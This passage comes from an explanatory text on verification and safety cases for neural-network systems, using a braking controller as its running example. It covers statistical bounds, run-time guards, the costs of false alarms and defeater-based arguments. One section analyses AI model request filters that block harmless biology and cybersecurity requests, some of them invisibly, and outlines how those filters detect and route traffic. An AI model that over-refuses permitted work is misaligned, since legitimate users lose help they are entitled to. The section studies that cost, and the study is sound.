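How much this saves depends on which part of testing takes the most work. Engineers who generate inputs on a computer can pick unresolved ones directly. If the inputs come from driving a real car, the car has to meet about 100,000 situations before 3,000 of them fall in the unresolved regions. The check then saves engineers from judging the other 97,000 results, but it doesn't reduce the driving.

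A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound on q to about 0.0016. It would also be a genuine counterexample, so the verdict for its region would change from inconclusive to refuted. If the engineers then repaired the network, they would need to repeat the proofs and the tests.

### What can break the bound

The bound depends on the operational profile. If traffic is denser than expected and the unresolved regions receive 10% of the inputs, the bound rises from 0.00003 to 0.0001, even if the mix of inputs within those regions stays the same.

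A change in the mix of inputs can do more damage. Suppose the controller fails on 10% of the inputs in one unresolved region and never fails in the other 299. The 3,000 tests put about ten inputs in each region, so they have a 37% chance of missing the fault. The bound is still correct for the original profile, because the faulty region receives so few inputs. But a car that spends all its time in that region, perhaps because its owner drives the same crowded road every day, will fail on one input in ten. The proofs hold however often inputs land in the proved regions.

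A hostile driver could deliberately create distances and speeds from the unresolved regions, so the factor of 0.03 would no longer apply. The 0.001 would not apply either, because an attacker who finds one input that makes the controller fail can use it repeatedly. Random tests give no bound against an attacker, so the safety case has to rely on the proofs alone.

Every test also needs a reliable way to tell whether the output is correct. A program can compare each of the braking controller's commands with the formula, but for a network that reads images, somebody has to know the right answer. If the method used to judge outputs misses a random 20% of failures, the bound on q rises only from 0.001 to 0.00125. But if that method is another network trained on the same images, it may make the same mistakes as the first and miss every failure, in which case 3,000 clean tests provide no evidence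 that q is small.

The bound applies to the probability of failure per input. A controller that makes one decision per second handles 33,000 inputs in about nine hours, so a failure probability of 0.00003 could mean an average of one failure every nine hours of driving. These failures would probably come in clusters, since distance and speed change little from one second to the next.

### A 1% doubt about the check

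The calculation also assumes that every proof is correct. Suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that the check has a bug that makes its proofs worthless. In the worst case, the controller then fails on every input in the "proved" regions. This possibility adds

0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097

to the failure probability, which is more than 300 times the bound of 0.00003.

The assessor could instead express the doubt as a loss of confidence. Someone who is 95% sure of the bound from the tests and 99% sure of the check can be at least 94% sure that the failure probability is below 0.00003. This claim sounds much better, but it leaves out how dangerous the system might be if the bound is wrong.

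Fortunately, the worst case is easy to rule out, because a controller that failed on every input in the proved regions would fail its first test there. It is therefore worth testing the proved regions too. If k tests there find no failure, the most damaging possibility left is a controller that fails on about one input in k. A controller that failed more often would probably have been caught, and one that failed less often would do less harm. The chance that such a controller passes all k tests is about 37%, so the doubt now adds at most about

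0.01 × 0.37/k.

This comes to 0.00004 after 100 tests and 0.000004 after 1,000. A thousand tests beyond the original 3,000 are enough to make the doubt about the check a minor part of the total. If the engineers run them on the deployed system, the tests also guard against differences between it and the system they checked.

The method is again conservative Bayesian inference, starting from a 99% belief that the controller never fails in the proved regions. The 99% figure is the weak point because there is so little data on how often real proofs turn out to be wrong. An assessor with 10% doubt rather than 1% would need roughly ten times as many tests in the proved regions.

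### Passing the remainder to another tool

Before testing, engineers can try a different verifier on the unresolved part. Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Model Checking*, propose that a verifier for ordinary programs should always return a condition under which the program satisfies the property being checked, rather than just report failure. The condition is "true" after a complete proof, and after a timeout it describes the part of the program that the verifier covered.

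One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first branch counts to a million in a loop, then checks that the counter reached a million. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. A verifier that reasons with general statements about the variables can easily prove the check after the loop, but it can't handle the multiplication, so it returns the condition that the product is at least 5. A verifier that tracks exact values gets 30 immediately, but it would have to step through the loop a million times. It can skip the loop and finish the proof if it is given the first verifier's condition.

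Beyer and colleagues tried this on 24 programs with a limit of 15 minutes per run. The exact-value verifier solved none of them and the more general one solved three. The two verifiers still solved only three when they ran in turn without passing on the condition. When the exact-value verifier passed its condition to the other, the pair solved 22.

Most verifiers can't read such conditions. In *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers*, Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues (2018) get around this with a reducer, a tool that takes the original program and the condition and writes a new program, the residual program, that contains the paths still to be checked. Any ordinary verifier or test generator can then work on the residual program.

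Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim, in *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!*, had already used residual programs for testing. They prove that the original program is safe if and only if the residual program is safe, so only that smaller problem needs checking. They also tried slicing, which deletes every statement that cannot affect an unproved property.

In a comparison on seven small programs, slicing reduced the number of tests for five of them, in one case from 16 to 6 and in another from 48 to 28. Building the residual program directly from the condition instead raised the 48 tests to 79, probably because the verifier had unrolled loops and so made the residual program longer. For four of the seven programs, testing the whole program was quickest, because building a residual program takes time.

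Tests like these cannot replace the 3,000 tests in the braking example. KLEE, the test generator that Czech and colleagues used, looks for inputs that reach as much of the code as possible. These inputs don't follow the operational profile, so 28 passes don't bound the failure probability.

### Weighting the regions by use

A condition from a verifier doesn't show how often the system will meet it in use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) adds this information for neural networks. The framework uses proofs for regions around sample inputs, an operational profile, and the assessor's confidence θ that the verifier and the other assumptions are right. If a share ε of the inputs falls outside the proved regions, the assessor can claim with confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε. Before any testing, the claim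 for the braking controller would be a failure probability of at most 3%, with 99% confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference then starts from this claim, and failure-free operation strengthens it.

The framework is an untested proposal with a worked illustration. It assumes that all inputs in a region have the same correct answer and that the operational profile never changes. The paper describes how to arrive at θ as "an open challenge".

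Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turned the idea into a working tool. It takes in a trained classifier and a data set, and divides the input space into small cells. It estimates the failure rate in each cell, usually by sampling, and returns an overall failure probability:

(share of inputs in cell 1 × failure rate in cell 1) + (share in cell 2 × rate in cell 2) + ...

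The 3% calculation for the braking controller has the same form, with a failure rate of 0 in the proved regions and 1 in the others. The researchers likewise suggest a rate of 1 for cells that nobody has time to evaluate.

On a simple problem, classifying points in a square, they used 62,500 cells and estimated a failure probability of 0.49%. Their 97.5% upper bound also rounds to 0.49%. However, their formula gives a bound of 0.88% with the variance they print, so either they printed standard deviations by mistake or the reported bound is too low.

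A bigger reason for caution is that the classifier got 1.8% of an ordinary test set wrong, nearly four times the estimate. This may be partly because, in cells with no labelled data, the tool assumes the network's most common answer is correct, so a cell where the network always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfect. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

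Images are harder still, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers compressed each image to 16 numbers and evaluated only the 23,000 most common cells, which at 6.7 seconds per cell is about 43 hours of computing. They estimated a failure probability of 23%, with no confidence bound. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) later presented safety-case templates built around the method and applied the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

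A recent method replaces the estimate with a guaranteed range. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, take in a network, a property and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of inputs. They start with a single box that contains more than 99.999% of the inputs, and then repeat four steps:

1. Pick the unresolved box that receives the largest share of the inputs.
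2. Sample points in it, favouring those whose outputs are close to the limit between safe and unsafe.
3. Use these points to cut the box into smaller ones, so that as few as possible straddle the limit.
4. Run a sound verifier on each smaller box and label it safe, unsafe or unresolved.

The shares of safe and unsafe boxes bound the probability that the network satisfies the property, just as proofs and counterexamples do for a set of test images.

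The researchers tested nine of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. The unresolved share was between 1.5% and 7.6%, so the 3% in the braking example is realistic for small networks like these. Each run took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. A simpler method, which always cuts a box across its longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine. For one network, the researchers' method proved the property for 92.3% of the inputs, refuted it for 2.8% and left 4.9% unresolved. The probability of satisfying the property was therefore between 92.3% and 97.2%, and the verdict for that network is refuted because at least 2.8% of the inputs violate the property.

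The unresolved share was much higher for a rocket-landing network with nine inputs, ranging from 8% to 65% depending on the version of the network and the property. Some of this may be due to a looser stopping rule, since the researchers stopped splitting boxes at a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.00001. But they acknowledge that the worst-case work still grows very fast with the number of inputs. All these percentages depend on the assumed Gaussian distribution, and real aircraft may meet a very different mix of situations.

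Exact maps are probably infeasible to compute for large networks. According to *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), finding the complete set of unsafe inputs is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. The paper therefore uses regions with a statistical guarantee that nearly all the inputs in them are of one kind. Such regions can help find weak spots, but a safety case should not list them as proved.

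### Keeping the system out of the unresolved regions

Engineers can also keep unresolved inputs from reaching the network, most simply by narrowing the permitted operating conditions. If all 300 unresolved regions of the braking controller involve closing speeds above 30 metres per second, the manufacturer could limit the car's own speed to 30. The proofs would then cover every permitted input. Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which operators start using a system under restrictions and relax them as confidence grows.

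The safety case then needs evidence that the restriction works. A limit on the car's own speed does not limit the closing speed if the other vehicle is coming towards it. A "dry roads only" rule requires evidence that the car detects rain reliably and can stop safely if it starts to rain during a journey.

Many unresolved regions don't match any rule a person could follow. In the method of Li, Chen and colleagues, the unresolved regions lie along the border between safe and unsafe inputs. No driver could avoid 300 scattered combinations of distance and speed, but a computer can look up each input and hand the unresolved ones to a simpler fallback. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, suggest using proved regions as run-time guards in this way. Their regions surround the centres of clusters of similar inputs, so a guard only has to measure how far a new input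 is from the nearest centre. If the input is inside a region, the guard can confirm that the network gives the same answer throughout that region, but not that the answer is right.

Another design switches to the fallback when the network's confidence in its answer is low. But a network can have high confidence on an input in an unresolved region, where the proof is missing, so engineers would have to show that the switch happens there too.

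Let d be the share of unresolved inputs that the guard misses, and r the fallback's failure probability on the inputs it receives. If q now stands for the network's failure probability on the missed inputs, the overall failure probability of the braking system is at most

0.03 × (d × q + (1 - d) × r).

Suppose the guard misses 1% of the unresolved inputs and the fallback fails once in 10,000. If nobody has tested the network in the unresolved regions, q could be as high as 1. The missed inputs then contribute up to 0.0003, which is 100 times the fallback's share and ten times the original bound of 0.00003. The 3,000 tests would bound all of the network's failures in the unresolved regions at 0.00003, even if the guard misses exactly the inputs on which the network fails.

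The fallback also needs testing. If it fails on 1% of the inputs it receives, it adds about 0.0003 to the overall failure probability, and the car would be safer with the tested network. A simple fallback is easier to verify, but the unresolved inputs may be difficult for any controller.

A different kind of guard checks the network's proposed action instead of where its input lies. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a set of control actions proved to be safe. In their cruise-control example, a formula determines whether a proposed acceleration belongs to this set, given the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Full braking is always in the set. They use the formula mainly to prove that a network chooses only safe actions, but a car could also evaluate it while driving and brake fully whenever the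 network proposes an action outside the set.

They also applied their method to a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. In some scenarios they proved it safe for an unlimited time. In others they listed all the regions containing counterexamples, and engineers could use that list to build a fallback.

In *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest*, Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck explain that combining proofs with run-time checks is appealing because a proof has to examine the entire system, while a run-time check only has to examine the run in progress. A guard on the network's actions therefore doesn't need a map of the unresolved regions, but it does need accurate measurements of distance and speed, and brakes that work as well as the proof assumes.

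## What false alarms cost

A guard that brakes hard whenever it can't confirm the network's choice will sometimes stop a car that was in no danger. The passengers get a jolt, and the driver behind may run into them. False alarms before release are less visible but can do more harm. Engineers spend time investigating them while customers wait, and if nobody can resolve the doubt, people who would have benefited from a safe system never get it. Engineers who have investigated many false alarms may also ignore the next alarm, which could be real.

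The developer pays to investigate a false alarm and notices that cost. People who would have benefited from a withheld system often don't know it exists, so their loss is easy to leave out of the decision.

### When to release after a failed check

Suppose that releasing a safe system brings 1 unit of benefit, releasing an unsafe one does 100 units of harm, and withholding a system brings nothing. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected gain from releasing it is

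(1 - p) - 100p.

After the inconclusive verdict in the earlier example, the probability is 4.8%, and release has an expected loss of about 3.9 units. If a search also finds no counterexample, the probability falls to 0.5%, which gives release an expected gain of about 0.5 units. Release breaks even at a probability of 1/101, or just under 1%. If the harm is L times the benefit, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + L).

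The system counts in the company example show how useful the search is. The company had 10,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe. The sound check failed all 100 unsafe systems and 1,980 safe ones. The search then found a counterexample in 90 of the unsafe systems.

| What the company releases | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | Net benefit if harm is 100 | Net benefit if harm is 1,000 |
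|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9,900 | 100 | -100 | -90,100 |
| Only systems with a proof | 7,920 | 0 | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| Also failed systems in which the search finds nothing | 9,900 | 10 | 8,900 | -100 |

If the harm is 100, searching the 2,080 failed systems adds 980 units, or 0.47 per system. Releasing them all without searching would lose 8,020 units, and withholding them all would gain nothing. The company should therefore pay for the search as long as it costs less per system than about half the benefit of a safe release.

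The search makes release worthwhile only if it finds more than about 80% of the violations. If earlier tests have left only hard violations, and the search finds 9% of those, the company should withhold the remaining systems whether it searches or not, though the search might still find a few faults to repair.

The sound check is worth more when the harm is greater. If the harm is 100, the company could skip the check, search all 10,000 systems and end up with the same 8,900 units, so the check only saves 7,920 searches. If the harm is 1,000, the company would lose 100 units by releasing every system that survives the search, but would still gain 7,920 by releasing only the proved ones, even though the check rejects a fifth of all safe systems.

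Withholding a system can also be temporary. Suppose a safe system would bring its benefit evenly over ten years, and one more year of work would settle for certain whether it is safe. At a 0.5% probability of danger, immediate release gains about 0.5 units on average. Waiting a year loses a tenth of the benefit but avoids all the harm, so it gains about 0.9 units, minus the cost of the work. Waiting is therefore better, even though the rule favours release over permanent rejection. If the work would take more than about five years, releasing now would be better.

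### Where the rule breaks down

The rule uses averages, which suits a company that makes thousands of small decisions. In the example, ten unsafe systems reach customers, and the benefits of the other 1,980 outweigh the harm. But if a single unsafe release could kill thousands of people or ruin the company, there may be no later benefits to make up for it, and a positive average is a poor reason to take the risk.

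When the harm is extreme, the break-even probability is also too low for engineers to measure. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the probability of danger has to be below one in a million. To lower it that far from 4.8%, a search would have to miss fewer than one violation in 50,000, and nobody could show that it does. Engineers then need a proof or a way to limit the harm, and some AI developers treat a model as dangerous until they can show that it isn't.

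The rule can also give the wrong answer when the people who decide don't bear all the consequences. Suppose a developer receives the whole benefit but would bear only a tenth of the harm. Its break-even point is 1/11, or about 9%, so it would release the system at 4.8% and expect to gain about 0.5 units, while everyone together would expect to lose 3.9. An official who is blamed for accidents but never for missed benefits has the opposite incentive, and may block the system at 0.5% or even 0.01%.

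Counting everyone's costs isn't enough either, because the benefits can outweigh the costs even if customers get all the benefits and people who live near the plant suffer all the harm. Those neighbours can reasonably object that other people's gains don't compensate them.

### Alarms that nobody investigates

Engineers don't always investigate a failed check. In *Astrée: Proving the Absence of Runtime Errors*, Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010) explain that an analyser for run-time errors reports some definite errors and a longer list of possible ones. They write that in the past users often fixed only the definite errors, because so many alarms were false that inspecting them all took too long. Those users removed some bugs but could not claim that none remained.

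The paper gives no figures for this, and three of its nine authors worked for AbsInt, which sells Astrée, so they had an interest in stressing how many false alarms other tools raise. But the workload makes the account plausible. In the Tencent software that Du and colleagues studied in 2026, 328 of 433 alarms (76%) were false, so an engineer would have to examine about four alarms to find one real bug. At half an hour each, the 5,000 unresolved alarms in Cousot's example of a large program would take one person 2,500 hours to examine, which is more than a year's work.

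A sound tool can be less useful than an unsound one if many of its alarms go unexamined. Suppose a program has 100 real faults, and a sound analyser raises an alarm for each of them along with 1,980 false alarms. If the team has time to examine 500 alarms and picks them at random, it will find about 24 faults. With a bug finder that detects only 90 of the faults but raises 60 false alarms, the same team could examine all 150 alarms and find all 90 faults. A team that mainly wants fewer bugs should choose the bug finder, though neither choice lets it claim that the program has no faults.

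Answering every alarm may take less work than one would expect from the number of alarms. Kästner and colleagues note that fixing one alarm usually makes several later ones disappear. At Airbus, two changes to the analysis removed all but 11 of 467 alarms. A team that estimates the work by multiplying the number of alarms by the time needed for one may give up on a proof it could have finished.

Some of the fixes create work later, though. Kästner and colleagues describe a program that reads the position of a switch and stores it in a small variable. Astrée warns that the value might not fit, because it has no information about the switch. The engineer knows the switch has eight positions and adds this as an annotation, which removes the alarm. But somebody has to check the annotation again whenever the program changes.

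### How competitions price mistakes

Organisers of verification competitions have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The 2026 edition of SV-COMP, the annual competition for tools that verify ordinary software, tested 61 verifiers for C programs on a collection of 36,402 tasks (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). SV-COMP's scores have been the same since 2021, and Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation* explicitly lists a score of zero for "unknown". The neural network competition, VNN-COMP, used the scores below in 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report, and kept them in 2026.

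| Answer | SV-COMP | VNN-COMP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "safe" | +2 | +10 |
| Correct "unsafe" | +1 | +10 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong "safe" | -32 | -150 |
| Wrong "unsafe" | -16 | -150 |

In SV-COMP, one wrong "safe" verdict cancels the points from 16 correct ones. A tool therefore gains on average by answering "safe" only if its chance of being right is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold in VNN-COMP is also about 94%.

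That is too low for the release decision above, where an unsafe system does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good. A tool tuned for the highest score could answer "safe" when it is only 95% confident, and a company that released systems on that basis would lose about 4 units per system on average. To match the company's stakes, SV-COMP would have to deduct 200 points for a wrong "safe" instead of 32.

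In both competitions, a tool that gives an inconclusive verdict on a safe system misses the points for a proof but loses none. This encourages developers to admit when their tool can't decide, which a safety case needs, but the score doesn't count the hours that engineers spend on the undecided cases.

SV-COMP's scoring can also produce a ranking that a safety engineer would reverse. Manino and colleagues tested eight C verifiers on neural network code. If every correct answer earns full points, PeSCo scores -247, with 24 correct "safe" answers, 25 correct "unsafe" answers and 10 wrong "safe" ones. A tool that always answered "unknown" would score zero. CBMC scores -1,194 at best, because it gave 121 wrong "unsafe" answers. For a safety case, though, PeSCo's ten wrong "safe" answers are much more dangerous than CBMC's false alarms.

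In 2026, SV-COMP introduced a ranking that avoids this problem by counting only "safe" answers. In that ranking, CBMC would lose no points, while PeSCo would score -272.

### Making a system easier to certify

Developers can also reduce false alarms by changing the system so that it is easier to prove safe with the check. For neural networks, this is called certified training. It rewards a network for having tight computed bounds, in addition to the usual reward for correct answers on the training examples. These two goals can conflict.

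For example, interval arithmetic could not prove "output at most 1.5" for the absolute-value network from earlier, because the computed bound was 2. If the developer multiplies the output by 0.75, the computed bound falls to 1.5 and the check passes. But the network now returns 0.75 when the input is 1. If the network is meant to return the absolute value, the developer has introduced an error of up to 0.25 into a network that was already accurate and safe.

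Splitting the input range at 0 would have proved the original network safe without changing it. Developers often have to choose between running more verification and accepting a less accurate network. Extra verification uses the developer's computers, usually once per version, while lower accuracy affects users every time they use the network. A developer who considers only the effects on itself will therefore sacrifice too much accuracy.

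A team can decide whether certified training is worthwhile by comparing the mistakes it adds with the mistakes it prevents. Suppose an image classifier handles a million images a day and certified training lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. It will make 10,000 more mistakes a day on ordinary images. If small changes to the images caused only 1,000 mistakes a day in the original network, users are worse off with the certified one, unless those 1,000 mistakes are much more harmful than the others. They might be if an attacker causes them deliberately.

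### Blocking harmless requests to an AI model

AI developers face a similar trade-off when they filter requests to a model. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is public and has strict filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters in these fields and is open only to vetted users. A false alarm here means that a filter blocks a harmless request. The filters are not sound in the sense used for verifiers, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes bypassing the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

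The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

Answering blocked requests with the older model reduces the loss from each false alarm, so the developer should block more. Suppose an answer to a harmless request is worth 1 unit from the new model and 0.9 from the older one, and the older model can't help with harmful requests. A false alarm then loses 0.1 units, instead of the 1 unit it would lose if the user got no answer. If helping with a harmful request does 100 units of harm, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.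 If blocked users got no answer, that threshold would be about 1%.

Anthropic chose what the system card calls "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than earlier models. The company accepts that its filters will keep blocking some harmless requests. It reports that they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

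When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks, so fewer sessions had a false alarm. But the average doesn't show how much the safeguards affected the people they blocked most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until the filter was more precise. Anthropic avoided that delay for everyone, but gave people with biology questions a weaker model.

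An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new filters block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of this drop comes from a more accurate filter and part from a narrower definition of what to block, since users may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. A relative reduction also doesn't show the false alarm rate, because falls from 10% to 4% and from 1% to 0.4% are both 60% reductions.

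Since the two versions are the same model, comparing their scores measures the loss from false alarms more directly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote to the results that attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. The filters that Anthropic released may therefore lower the score by less than 5.1 percentage points. The loss also depends on what happens after a block. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened, so a false alarm there counted as a complete failure.

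Users can only complain about false alarms they can see. Fable 5 also had safeguards against using it to develop advanced language models, and users could not see these at first. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it adapted its filters to new threats. A researcher who gets a worse answer without notice may blame the model or the question, and the developer then misses a report that could have helped it correct the filter.

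Vetting users can also reduce the harm from false alarms, because a request that would be suspicious from a stranger may be routine for a known laboratory. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to approved life scientists and plans to do the same for cybersecurity specialists. At launch, only a set of US organisations had access, so a vaccine researcher in Brazil with the same harmless request would get the weaker model.

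## How to write a failed check into the argument

When engineers stop working on a failed check, the result has to go into the safety case. If the verdict is "refuted", the claim is false, so the team has to change the system or the claim. If the verdict is "inconclusive", the claim may still be true but lacks the support a proof would have given it. The team can support it with other evidence or mark it as undeveloped, which means nobody has yet given a good enough reason to believe it.

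In the braking controller example, the check proved that the network brakes at least as hard as a formula requires in 9,700 of 10,000 regions, and it was inconclusive in the other 300. The claim "the network satisfies the property on every input" is unsupported because it needs support in all 10,000 regions, and a single genuine counterexample would make it false.

### Three kinds of defeater and a gap

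Eliminative argumentation builds a safety case by listing the reasons to doubt a claim and removing them one at a time. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt, that the method uses. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim could be false even if the evidence is right.

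| What the team learns about the braking network | Kind of doubt | Effect on "satisfies the property on every input" |
|---|---|---|
| The network brakes too gently on one allowed input | Rebutting | The claim is false |
| The verifier has a bug that affects its bounds | Undermining | The proofs no longer count until the team reruns them |
| The car runs a newer version of the network | Undercutting | The proofs are correct but are about another network |
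| The check is inconclusive in 300 regions | A gap in the evidence | The claim is unsupported there |

An inconclusive verdict may also count against the claim, depending on the check's false alarm rate. If the check seldom fails safe systems, the safety case should treat the verdict as counter-evidence. If the check fails most safe systems, the verdict is little more than missing evidence.

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) calls such a gap an assurance deficit, defined as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. In its example, a program must always return a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The paper advises the team to ask how likely the missing analysis would be to find such a loop. After an inconclusive check, the team has more information, because it knows where in the system the proof failed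 and can search there first.

Hawkins and colleagues also recommend writing two linked arguments. The safety argument contains claims about the system and its hazards, and the confidence argument gives the reasons to trust the safety argument. A counterexample is a fact about the system, so it belongs in the safety argument. An inconclusive verdict belongs in the confidence argument, where the team has to show that it has identified the remaining uncertainties and that they are too small to cause concern. A busy reader may look only at the safety argument and never learn about the 300 regions, so the claim itself needs to state its limits.

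### How a doubt reaches the main claim

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, describes a stricter method. Developers are asked to search for defeaters and try to build the opposite case, because people who want a system to be safe tend to notice the evidence that it is.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, trace the effect of a doubt by marking each claim true, false or unsupported. If nobody has investigated a doubt about a claim, that claim becomes unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the main claim of the safety case. An open doubt therefore stops the team from calling the case complete, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

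A claim in a safety case can be true even if a claim supporting it is false. Suppose the argument for a car's safety is that its network always brakes hard enough, and somebody finds an input on which it doesn't. The claim about the network is then false, but the claim that the car is safe is only unsupported, because a separate emergency brake might still stop the car in time.

A team can deal with a defeater by showing that the doubt is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument, for instance by adding a monitor that catches the dangerous condition while the system is running. If the flaw is small enough, the team can also accept it openly as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping resolved defeaters in the file as commentary, so that later engineers with the same worry can see how the team answered it.

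The loss of a British military aircraft shows why a safety case has to state its open items in its conclusion. On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that an exposed hot pipe ignited leaking fuel.

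BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's finding that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, so their combined share was less than 70%, and both included hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the duct containing the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off.

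"Open" was the right label for H73, because BAE Systems had not assessed the hazard properly. Under Assurance 2.0, that label would have left the main claim unsupported until somebody did. Better record-keeping might still not have saved the aircraft. The review, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, also found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

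### Which doubts a team may accept

*The Nimrod Review* does not imply that every doubt must disappear before a system enters service. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes the view that a safety case is complete once the team has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. It lists three kinds of residual doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth. The braking controller could have all four:

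- Deductiveness doubt concerns gaps in the logic. The 10,000 regions might not cover every input the car can meet.
- Evidential doubt concerns the evidence, for example whether the verifier has a bug.
- Interior doubt concerns a step that is logically valid but may not hold in the setting where the team uses it. "The network brakes as hard as the formula requires, so the car stops in time" may fail on ice.
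- Contextual doubt, the addition, concerns outside conditions that the developer can't control. Traffic might become denser after the car goes on sale.

If the list of doubts is complete, the claim can be false only if at least one of the doubts is right. The probability that the claim is false is then at most the sum of the doubts' probabilities, however the doubts are related. With four doubts at 1% each, the team can be at least 96% confident in the claim. The weak point is the assumption that the list is complete, because the sum leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of.

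Small doubts can also add up to a large one. Assurance 2.0 distinguishes doubts that are significant on their own, minor doubts that matter only in large numbers, and doubts that are negligible even in large numbers. Alarms that engineers have dismissed by hand are typical minor doubts. If each dismissal has an independent 1% chance of hiding a real fault, the chance of at least one hidden fault is about 10% with ten dismissed alarms and 63% with a hundred. A team that assesses each alarm separately could accept all hundred without noticing the combined risk.

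Counting resolved doubts is a poor substitute for assessing how much each one matters. Goodenough and colleagues proposed reporting confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, which would give the braking controller 9,700 out of 10,000. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this measure does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The score is also easy to inflate. If the team splits each proved region into ten, it rises to 97,000 out of 97,300, or 99.7%, although the unresolved regions still receive 3% of the inputs.

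### Four ways to word the same result

"Verified safe" would be wrong in two ways as a one-line summary of the braking controller's result. The check proved nothing about 300 of the regions, and the property concerns only how hard the network brakes, which is one part of the car's safety. A manager who reads this wording might also cancel the tests that the 300 regions still need.

"97% verified" is better but ambiguous. It could mean 97% of the regions, 97% of the inputs the car will meet, 97% of the safety requirements, or a 97% chance that the controller is safe. The first two are equal here only because the engineers drew the regions so that each would receive the same share of inputs. If the regions had been equal in size, 97% of them might have received almost all the inputs or only half. Some readers would also assume the other 3% had failed.

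"No violations found" is true, but it would also be true if the check had proved nothing and nobody had searched for a counterexample. It leaves out both the 9,700 proofs, which are the team's strongest evidence, and the 300 gaps. The phrase is useful only with a description of the search.

A full statement takes a paragraph. The version numbers, dates and search effort below are invented:

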